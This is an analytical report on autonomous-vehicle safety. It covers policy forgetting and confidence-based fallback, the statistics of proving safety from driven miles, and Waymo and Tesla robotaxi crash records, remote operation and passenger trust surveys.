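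But replay protects only what the developer has stored. When "stationary" came first, there were no earlier groups to replay, and the policy collapsed. The researchers also stored nothing from the policies' original training. Diffusion Planner's path error on "high-speed", an eighth group used only for testing, rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres despite replay. More than half of that rise came with the first update, and the missing parameter averaging may account for part of it. A company that still has its original training data could replay some of that too.

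Joint retraining trains on all the groups at once, in random order. With all parameters trainable, PlanTF scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 when it learned the groups one by one. Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822 instead of 0.318. Shuffling prevented much of the damage, which is good evidence for retraining centrally on shuffled data, but neither policy beat its deployed version.

### Keeping the old policy until the new one is credibly better

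Another way to deal with forgetting is to keep the old policy in the car. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) claim in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* that more training is guaranteed to improve or maintain performance. They report that their system matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. In an earlier paper, *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the default was a rule-based policy. The learned policy took over only when the default seemed to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy was high.

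Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a closely related method from the same research group:

1. Draw several new datasets at random from the recorded experience. Each is as large as the original, but some drives appear in it more than once and others not at all.
2. Train a separate value network on each dataset, starting from different random parameters.
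3. At each decision, let every network rate the learned policy's action and the default policy's action.
4. Use the learned action only if its average rating is at least as high, enough of the networks prefer it, and the training data contain enough similar cases.

Suppose the default policy would stop behind the van and the learned policy would pass it. Eight of ten networks select passing, but the developer requires more than 90% agreement, so the car stops. After more training, all ten select passing, and the car passes. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on left turns across oncoming traffic and report that the method outperformed the default policy even when the learned policy was poorly trained.

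The guarantee depends on the value estimates, which Zhou and colleagues assume approach the true values given enough data and training that works properly. Resampling the data shows how much the estimates depend on which drives happened to be in the dataset, but it can't reveal a danger that none of the drives contained. If the policy's input leaves out the ladder on the back of the van, the scene looks like an ordinary parked van, which is common in the dataset, and all ten networks may agree on passing too close.

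"Better" also means a higher expected reward, which can come with less safe driving. Suppose passing the van saves time worth 1 point, a crash loses 100 points, and passing adds half a percentage point to the chance of a crash. Passing gains 1 point and loses an expected 0.5, so the rule correctly selects passing, although this makes a crash more likely. A developer who wants a guarantee about crashes has to compare the crash risk separately.

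Switching between policies also causes problems. The networks rate both actions with values learned by Q-learning, which normally assumes that the learned policy makes the later decisions, but the guarantee is that the result will be at least as good as if the default policy had driven throughout. The learned policy may also steer the car into a position that the default policy handles badly, such as halfway past the van with a bus approaching, and handing back control then does little to help.

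A rule that is usually right can still cause many regressions. If the learned policy takes over in 1,000 kinds of situation and the estimates are wrong for 2% of them, driving gets worse in 20 of them even as the average improves.

Keeping a tested policy as the default is still much safer than replacing it after every round of training. A developer could apply the same principle to whole releases by sending out a new version only if the confidence interval for its improvement lies above zero. In ContinualDrive, that rule would have blocked all 24 final versions. With so few test scenarios, it would also block many versions that were slightly better.

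### What a clean record can prove

Even a large simulated test can't show how often people will die on real roads. A developer needs miles of real driving to estimate that, and a simple rule gives the strongest safety claim that a record with no deaths can support.

If every mile carries the same chance F of a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF) for small F. After n miles with no deaths, the 95% upper limit on F is the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting e^(−nF) = 0.05 gives nF = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n deaths per mile.

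*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that must be driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

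Such a record would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are better takes much more driving. The last row of the table gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating a reduction with 95% confidence, assuming the cars' true rate is 20% below the human one.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
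| Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a lower rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries and crashes are far more practical to measure than deaths, though a fall in minor crashes doesn't prove that deaths have fallen too. The distance needed to demonstrate an improvement also grows as the cars get safer, because there are fewer events to count. If a fleet already crashes a tenth as often as human drivers, demonstrating a further 20% reduction takes about 650 million miles, instead of the 65 million needed at the human crash rate.

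### How much evidence survives an update

The 3/n rule assumes the same risk on every mile, and an update can change that risk. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, called it unreasonable to expect NHTSA to drive each car a billion miles for every new software release (*Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety*, Streetsblog California, 2022).

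If no evidence carried over between versions, a developer with monthly releases would have to collect its safety evidence again every month. RAND's 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles before the next version arrived. Even if nobody died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 150 times the human rate. Today's robotaxi fleets are larger but face the same difficulty. Counting all the old miles would be just as wrong, because the update may have introduced a fatal mistake.

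A sensible middle course is to find out where the new version drives differently and test it there. Suppose its behaviour changes on one mile in every 1,000. The old record still applies to the other 999, so the developer has to examine only the changed miles. To show that these raise the overall death rate by no more than a tenth of the human rate, the developer needs about 2.75 million changed miles without a death. Collecting them would take 2.75 billion miles of ordinary driving, but a simulator can skip the unchanged miles. The result then depends on how realistic the simulator is and whether the developer has found all the changes.

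The 3/n rule also helps with that search. If a developer compares the old and new versions in 10,000 situations drawn at random from the fleet's driving and finds no regressions, the new version could still do worse in up to 0.03% of situations. In a fleet that encounters a million situations a day, that might mean up to 300 regressions. Most would probably be harmless, but the comparison can't show that.

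ContinualDrive suggests that the amount of earlier evidence that still applies after an update varies widely. In the main runs, each PlanTF update changed the result in 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it was training on, so a developer could rely on very little of the old record. Diffusion Planner with replay finished its whole series of updates with only 3 of 56 results changed.

Counting miles is not a practical way to test the safety of a car that keeps changing its own parameters. At 15,000 km a year, the car would need almost 30,000 years to drive 275 million miles. Miles from other cars would count only to the extent that those cars still drove the same way.

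### Deploy early or wait?

In *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND report, Kalra and Groves (2017) argue that keeping automated cars off the road until they are almost perfect could lead to more deaths. They compare introducing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

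RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example in which cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If the cars instead go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000.

The assumption that cars already on the road keep getting safer decides the result. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model does not predict the pace of improvement. The user supplies that pace and the extent to which existing cars can receive upgrades.

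As a simplified example, suppose 35,000 people would die on the roads each year without automated cars, and that automated cars do half of all driving from the day they go on sale.

- Cars that are 10% safer save 1,750 lives a year. If they never improve, they save 52,500 in 30 years.
- If we wait 20 years for cars that are 90% safer, they save 15,750 lives a year for the remaining ten years, or 157,500.
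- If the early cars become 90% safer after 15 years, they save 262,500 over the 30 years.

Early deployment therefore saves far more lives than waiting if the cars improve, but far fewer if they don't. Its advantage also depends on whether the cars must be deployed to improve. If developers could reach 90% after 15 years using simulation and supervised test cars, waiting until then would save 236,250 lives, and the advantage of starting early would shrink to 26,250.

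RAND's article argues that wider use speeds up improvement because the cars learn from more miles. That is plausible, since rare situations are easier to find with a large fleet. But ContinualDrive shows that more data does not guarantee a better policy, so someone has to check each update against the version it replaces. RAND's argument can still be right, because a company can reject bad updates and try again for years.

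Kalra herself warns that a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, and thinks the best time to start is probably between the two extremes. She also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to show, before the cars are widely used, that they have reached a given level of safety. RAND discloses that her husband was then president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and says that this did not influence the report.

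By her earlier formula, demonstrating a death rate 10% below the human one, with the same confidence and power as before, takes about 51 billion miles. Showing the same improvement in reported crashes takes about 290 million miles, which is still 13 years for a fleet of 100 cars. If automated cars did 2% of all US driving, they would cover that distance in about two days, so a developer could check every monthly release for a change in its crash rate. Checking for a change in the death rate would take the same fleet about ten months on a single version.

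## What happens to safety when nobody supervises from inside the car

Crash rates are also the best evidence on how a car drives when nobody inside it can take over.

The dangers of driving without a supervisor differ between training and service. Developers avoid most of the danger in training by doing unsupervised practice in simulators. In service, the danger comes from the mistakes a policy still makes after passing its developer's tests. Robotaxi companies now have enough driverless miles to measure part of that danger.

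### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
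| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over the whole distance, this works out to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,023 expected for human drivers. Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, compared with an expected 58.

An injury crash is one in which anyone reported an injury, inside or outside the Waymo car. Waymo takes these crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It counts a crash as serious if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury. The human crash rates come from police records and exclude freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It also weights the human rates toward the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense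 city streets have more crashes per mile.

Waymo leaves crashes out of its count if nothing touched its car. If a Waymo car stopped abruptly and two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash wouldn't count. Police records also leave out such crashes for human drivers, so the comparison uses the same rule for both, but the omission could matter for a car that brakes in unusual ways.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that robotaxi companies had reported to NHTSA. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. Only 22% of the 736 incidents that qualified for the study met this test, even counting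 the doubtful ones. Waymo had 64 crashes of this kind in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The judgments are subjective, and the mileage still comes from Waymo. Some of the detailed results are also less favourable. Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly above the human one, though it had only two crashes there. It had three crashes with cyclists, about as many as human drivers would have had. (Waymo's own, much longer record has 9 injury crashes with cyclists against an expected 65.)

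Waymo and IIHS disagree about how often human drivers crash, and most of the disagreement is about San Francisco. The IIHS rates in the table include the same allowance for unreported injury crashes that Waymo makes.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.87 |

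The most likely reason is that Waymo weights its San Francisco figure towards the dense streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the overall result depend heavily on a statistical adjustment in one city. With the lower San Francisco figure, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 71% instead of 82%, which is still a large improvement.

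Part of the improvement is unrelated to driving skill, because nobody was riding in 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, so there were fewer people to hurt. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also cites critics who say the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. That is a fair objection to calling Waymo better than a careful driver in a new car. But emergency braking mainly stops a car from hitting something in front of it, and the largest drop was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404.

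Rear-end collisions fell least. They make up 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, about half the total. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS sample, the other vehicle hit the Waymo car. The driver behind is usually to blame, but a car that brakes unexpectedly makes such crashes more likely.

The record is too short to show that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. They have been involved in at least one death, so by Kalra and Paddock's calculation the company would need about 435 million miles to show that they are probably no worse than human drivers. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human death rate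 also includes people whom the other driver killed.

Those 271 million miles also span many software versions, and the results have, reassuringly, held up through the updates. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported reductions of 80% in injury crashes and 91% in serious ones after 127 million miles. The distance has since more than doubled, and both figures have improved slightly.

These results are not evidence that other companies' cars are safe, and most of those companies publish little or no mileage. Cruise, a former rival, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample that may have been serious enough to report to the police, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate without its mileage. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A human driver might have realised that someone was under the car and kept it still.

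### Tesla takes out the monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor aboard. It reported 14 crashes in the first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Rides without a monitor began in January 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and one million by 3 September, after Tesla had removed the monitors from most of its cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area. California's permit rules still require monitors in the Bay Area.

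The early record of Tesla's robotaxis looked alarming. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) divides an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes and compares the result with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. By that comparison, Tesla's cars would crash nearly nine times as often, even with monitors aboard.

The comparison is unfair to Tesla in two ways. A fleet's figure counts its crashed vehicles, whereas the human figure counts crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. By Waymo's calculation, there is one crashed vehicle for roughly every 300,000 miles that Americans drive. Robotaxi companies also have to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. If only 22% of Tesla's reports were serious enough, as Teoh and colleagues found for other companies, the 14 would fall to 3, or 3.8 per million miles, close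 to the human rate of 3.5 in Austin. The share may be quite different for Tesla, and three crashes are too few to estimate a rate, so we can't tell from the early record whether Tesla's cars were dangerous or safe. Written descriptions of the crashes would have helped, but Tesla withheld all of them as confidential business information, while Waymo and several others publish theirs.

### Zero injuries and 43 reports

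In October 2026 Tesla published a safety report claiming no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, the miles were driven between 22 January and 18 October, 68% of them in Austin. About 862,000 were at night and 113,000 in rain. Tesla also claims no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

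A clean record over 3.11 million miles rules out only rates above about one injury crash per million miles, by the 3/n rule. Tesla's estimate for human drivers is 2.9 per million, so the claim, if complete, is decent evidence that its cars injure people less often than human drivers would on comparable streets. It doesn't show that they are as safe as Waymo's, because a fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million would average two injury crashes over this distance and have a 12% chance of none. The record isn't evidence either way on serious injuries, because human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have about a 50% chance of causing none over that distance.

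It will take time to establish whether the claim is complete, because two-thirds of the miles date from the last six and a half weeks of the period and injuries can come to light late. EVXL reports that five months after a July 2025 crash, Tesla amended its report to add that someone had been to hospital. That injury doesn't count against the October claim, which excludes all miles driven with a monitor aboard.

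NHTSA's crash files offer a partial check. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI and edited by staff, they contained 43 Tesla robotaxi reports by November 2026, with a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which relays the news site Electrek, gives the same median and a maximum of 29 mph. Both articles rely on the same federal file. They fit Tesla's account of minor scrapes, but neither breaks down all 43 reports by injury and by whether a monitor was aboard. A proper check of the zero would need both breakdowns.

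Dividing 43 by 3.11 million miles would also be a mistake, because the 43 include crashes with monitors aboard, while the mileage excludes miles driven with them. A crash listed at low speed may still have caused harm, because the file gives the robotaxi's own speed. If a pickup hits a robotaxi stopped in traffic at 30 mph, the entry is zero. In the IIHS sample, 14% of the incidents involving a stationary robotaxi were possibly serious enough to involve the police.

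The more worrying Tesla crashes are in a separate file from the one on automated driving. In September 2026 the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had four crashes with test drivers supervising. One was at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and two of the others caused minor injuries. Tesla reported them as crashes of a Level 2 driver-assistance system, though a robotaxi under test is arguably Level 4 under SAE's scheme.

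A crash count also misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. TecnoAndroid reports that NHTSA is looking into claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded the speed limit near schools. The cars hit nobody, so these trips count as safe miles.

In December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. Until Tesla clarifies this, nobody can use the figure to calculate a driverless crash rate.

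### Why supervised miles are a poor guide

Tesla has far more experience with customers supervising the car. Its supervised system had covered more than 12 billion miles by July 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026). Company executives have variously said that the system goes about twice as far between collisions as manual driving and that it is ten times safer than human drivers.

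Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* found that Tesla compared its rate of crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag with a federal rate that included much milder crashes. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many recent safety features. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters considered it misleading marketing. Tesla acknowledges that differences in reporting and in the mix of vehicles could push the US average too high or too low.

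Even with those errors corrected, supervised driving would be a poor guide to how the same system drives alone, mainly because the human prevents some of the crashes. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reports Tesla's claim of about 5 million supervised miles per major collision, or 0.2 collisions per million miles. That figure is consistent with a rate of 0.4 for the system alone, if drivers prevented half of the crashes it would otherwise have had, or a rate of 4, if they prevented 95%.

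The roads also differ, because customers use the supervised system on highways, while Tesla's driverless service has mostly kept to slower city streets. Changes in the mix of roads can even distort comparisons of the same system over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a sceptical blog post, cites Tesla figures in which the share of supervised miles driven away from highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If such miles are five times as dangerous as highway miles, this shift alone raises the crash rate by 10%. The post's claim that the system has become less safe needs to be corrected for at least this shift.

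Crash counts also depend on reporting rules. NHTSA raised its damage threshold in June 2025, so Tesla today would not have to report many small scrapes of the kind Waymo had to report in 2023. Companies also choose where to remove the supervisor, and a sensible company starts with the streets where its cars already do well. Driverless miles can therefore have a lower crash rate than supervised ones even if removing the supervisor made every trip riskier.

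For these reasons, nobody outside the companies can say how much the person in the car added to safety. At Waymo, 25 of the 89 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly serious enough to report to the police happened outside driverless operation. Waymo publishes no mileage for its supervised cars, so these counts can't be used to compare crash rates with and without a supervisor.

### What a fair comparison needs

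Many of the gaps are in record-keeping. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles by month, place and operating mode, and want NHTSA's records to show who or what was controlling the car just before impact. They also ask for a standard injury scale and a limit on how much of each crash description companies may black out. Their method of reading every description can't keep pace with growing fleets. Federal records list 797 crashes in six months for Waymo alone, according to Infobae. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

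Better records would not stop companies from choosing the easiest streets for driverless service. A company could remove the effect of that choice with an experiment that randomly chose each day which cars carried a monitor who could take over. All the cars would use the same streets and software version, and the company would compare injury crashes between the two groups. If the driverless cars had Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and monitors halved it, each group would need to drive about 68 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence. At 25 mph, the monitors would spend 2.7 million hours in the cars.

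No company is likely to pay for enough driving to measure injury rates. Measuring hard braking and near-misses would take much less driving because they are far more frequent than injuries, but someone would first have to show that they predict injuries. Simulating what would have happened at each takeover if the human had not intervened would be cheaper still.

### Driving from a desk

A car with nobody responsible inside may still get help from someone far away. Tesla allows remote driving, while Waymo relies on remote assistance, in which people only give advice.

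By October 2026, Tesla had reported five collisions that happened after a remote operator took control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays Electrek's reading of the NHTSA file. In the earliest, in Austin in July 2025, the car was stuck and the safety monitor aboard couldn't get it moving. A remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. The other three cars hit a tree stump, a dumpster and, in Dallas, a parked SUV that the operator was trying to squeeze past at 0.4 mph.

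These five collisions made up about one in seven of the 36 robotaxi reports at the time. That share is high given that remote operators probably drive very few of the miles, but they handle the awkward situations, such as a narrow gap between a concrete mixer and a parked car. Tesla doesn't publish how often they take over, so the collision rate per takeover is unknown. If they had taken over 10,000 times, for example, the rate would be one in 2,000.

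Motorhead argues that the five cases cast doubt on Tesla's claim to have a Level 4 system, but they don't settle the matter. A Level 4 system must be able to stop safely by itself, but a person may get it moving again after that. A case in which a remote operator had to prevent a crash would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its staff had never driven a car remotely in service. Staff can make recommendations, which the system may accept or reject. The one exception is a tool that lets a trained employee move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, with fixed steering angles. Waymo said it had used the tool only in training. Moving a car this way would be remote driving under SAE's definition, though of a very restricted kind.

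The federal files are little help in comparing remote driving with remote assistance. Teoh and colleagues point out that the files use a single category for both. The files also list every driverless Waymo crash in the IIHS sample as having no operator, although Waymo is known to use remote assistance. A search of the files would therefore find no Waymo crashes that followed bad remote advice, even if some had occurred.

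Delay is the main argument against remote driving. If video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes 0.1 seconds to get back, a car at 50 km/h travels another 4 metres in that time, on top of the distance it covers while the operator reacts. At 9 mph it travels 1.2 metres, enough to hit a barrier, and at 2 mph only 27 centimetres. The delay can also make operators overcorrect, as Kelly and colleagues warned about DAgger. A remotely driven car must still be able to stop safely by itself in case the connection drops.

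With remote advice, the system handles everything that has to happen within a second, so a slow answer mostly means a longer wait. Waiting can be dangerous if the car is stopped in a traffic lane. The adviser also sees the street only through the car's cameras. If a ladder sticking out of a parked van is hard to see on the screen, the adviser may confirm that the way is clear. If the system has missed the ladder too, it has no basis for rejecting the advice.

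### Many cars, few helpers

Remote help saves labour only if each person looks after many cars. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, roughly Waymo's size, if each car asks for help once an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, 33 people would be busy at any time on average. A company might put 50 on duty to keep waits short. Remote helpers avoid much of the attention problem of a supervisor in the car because they don't have to watch uneventful driving for hours, but they have to make sense of an unfamiliar street within seconds.

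The calculation assumes that the cars run into difficulty at different times. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a city, and 1,000 cars stop and request confirmation before crossing. Even if all 50 people do nothing else, they can answer only 100 requests a minute, so the last car waits ten minutes. By then the first cars have reached the next junction without working lights and are sending new requests. The stopped cars block the junctions, perhaps with an ambulance behind them. A mobile network failure would be worse, because no car could get an answer.

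Hiring enough people for the worst day would give up most of the savings. It would be better to let the cars treat a junction with failed traffic lights as an all-way stop without requesting advice, and to have them pull out of the traffic lane before they wait for help. Developers can test both in simulation by cutting off advice to the whole fleet at once and measuring how many lanes the cars block and for how long.

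Cars that run the same software can all fail in the same way at the same time, which human drivers rarely do. The company may then have to withdraw the whole fleet from some roads. Waymo did this in May 2026, when it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. NHTSA's data included no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, so the pause there seems to have come before any reported crash of that kind. The number of crashes per million miles would not reveal such a weakness in advance, and it excludes the harm from a thousand cars standing still.

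## What happens to trust when the supervisor is gone

A company can remove the supervisor whenever it chooses. Passengers and other road users then have to decide whether to trust the car, and they may trust it more or less than its driving justifies.

### Too much trust and too little

Trust is an attitude of the person relying on a car, while a car that drives safely is trustworthy whether or not anyone trusts it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explain that trust guides how people rely on systems too complex to understand completely. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that people rely on the system for that and no more. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as an exact match with the system's capabilities and actual performance.

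Lee and See call inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of a system's capabilities "disuse". Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* gives an example of misuse, reporting that 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names such as Autopilot to drive without any supervision. A driver who believes this may be reading a message when a Level 2 car drifts towards a parked van.

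Too little trust can also cause a crash. *Do you trust me?*, a study of automated evasive manoeuvres, cites earlier research in which drivers with low trust were more likely to take over during critical manoeuvres. If the car is already steering around a child who has run into the road, a nervous driver who grabs the wheel may steer back towards the child. Someone who refuses a safe robotaxi and drives home tired is also at greater risk.

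People may demand more of a self-driving car than of a human driver, even when told the two are equally safe. *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, reports four studies in China and South Korea in which participants wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. When told that the two were equally safe, participants accepted less risk from the self-driving vehicle, and lower trust accounted for the difference. They may have doubted that the two were equally safe, or believed it and still held a company to a higher standard than a neighbour, so their lower trust was not necessarily poorly calibrated.

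### Rides with and without an attendant

To measure what an attendant adds to trust, researchers would have to send comparable passengers along the same route with and without one. The available ride studies use weaker designs.

Some studies hid the attendant. On a ride in Berlin, researchers introduced the operator as a "minute-taker" so that passengers would think the vehicle was driving without human input, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019). *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* describes 119 people who rode a shuttle in Berlin with a "hidden steward on board". Hiding the steward is a safe way to study an apparently driverless ride, but the steward was hidden from all 119 passengers, so their answers can't show what difference an openly introduced one would have made. Having another adult in the vehicle may also be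 reassuring in itself.

Luger-Bazinger, Zankl and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers during Driverless Shuttle Rides*, removed the steward. Passengers rode alone on one trip. On another, an actor posing as a passenger played loud music, stood too close and waved his arms. On a third, the shuttle stopped without warning for about six minutes. The researchers concluded that easy contact with someone in a control room would make passengers feel significantly safer. They did not repeat the rides with a steward aboard for comparison.

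The actor's ride shows that an attendant does more than guard against bad driving. *How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers' Views* (Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues) lists an earlier Spanish study of 1,062 shuttle users, in which women were more satisfied than men but more hesitant to ride alone. If the women were worried about other passengers, a better driving policy wouldn't help, but a voice link might.

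Fonzone and colleagues surveyed 490 passengers on an automated bus in Scotland that reached 80 km/h in ordinary traffic. The technology exceeded the expectations of 61.7% of them. Willingness to use a bus with no staff was one of the main predictors of how passengers rated the experience. But they answered the questionnaire after the ride, so a good ride may have made them willing, or enthusiasts may have been inclined to like both the ride and the idea of a bus with no staff from the start.

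Öztürker (2026), in *On the Bright Side of Vehicle Automation*, asked people in the Dutch city of Helmond to choose between hypothetical transport services before and after a short ride in an automated minibus. After the ride, minibuses with a fixed route and timetable appealed more to those who had enjoyed it or valued supervision on board. If the second group liked these minibuses more because of the supervision, some of that gain could disappear once the supervisor is gone.

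*Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the rides closest to real driverless service. In Guangzhou, 30 people took their first trip in a commercial robotaxi and rated their trust from 1 to 7 every two minutes. Trust rose over the ride for 11 people, fell for one, stayed constant for two and fluctuated for the other 16. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a general increase, which is a generous reading because trust fluctuated for more than half the participants. Two researchers sat in the car throughout, though neither could drive it.

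These studies show that many people are comfortable in an automated vehicle once they are in it, but none gives an effect size for the attendant alone.

### People who have ridden and people who haven't

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Overall, 71% would be uncomfortable.

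A later survey by Cox Automotive is more favourable. Among people who had ridden in a robotaxi, 83% said the ride had improved their view of autonomous vehicles, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). Among those who hadn't, 61% were uncomfortable without a human driver and 64% wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18% had used a robotaxi. Pew's figure was 5% only eight months earlier, and growth on that scale would mean more than 30 million new riders. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of people or worded the question differently, so the difference between them is not good evidence of a trend.

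Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in the wild*, surveyed 811 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, where driverless cars are common. Of the robotaxi passengers, 82% trusted the cars to be safe, compared with 43% to 45% of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who had not ridden in one. Fewer passengers worried about malfunctions (45%, against 63% of pedestrians and cyclists), but about 55% of every group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. Overall, 61% of respondents trusted the cars, against 13% nationally, partly because nearly half the sample had ridden in one. If only one in five had, the overall figure would have been about 52%.

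Much of the gap could exist even if no ride changed anyone's mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people already trust driverless cars. If 200 of the 300 take a ride but only 50 of the other 700 do, 80% of riders trust the cars, compared with 13% of non-riders. Cox's 83% is better evidence of a change because it comes from asking people whether their own view had improved. But it depends on their memory and again covers only people who chose to ride.

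Familiarity with robotaxis may increase confidence in them even among people who have never ridden in one. In an earlier JD Power study, confidence was 34% among non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% among non-riders in general. But people in those cities may already have been more open to new technology, a possibility Guirado and colleagues also raise about the Bay Area.

Attitudes outside the United States vary widely. In a YouGov poll of eight countries, reported in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, 43% of people in Singapore said they would be comfortable riding in a self-driving car, compared with 31% in the United States and 20% in Britain.

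Passengers learn very little about a robotaxi's safety from a pleasant ride. If a robotaxi had ten times as many injury crashes per mile as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison, its passengers would still have a 99.96% chance of avoiding one on a ten-mile trip. Unless they noticed near misses, nearly all of them could leave with a better opinion of a very dangerous car. Riders can judge comfort themselves, but to know how far to trust the car's safety, they need crash records covering millions of miles, and those records mostly come from the company.

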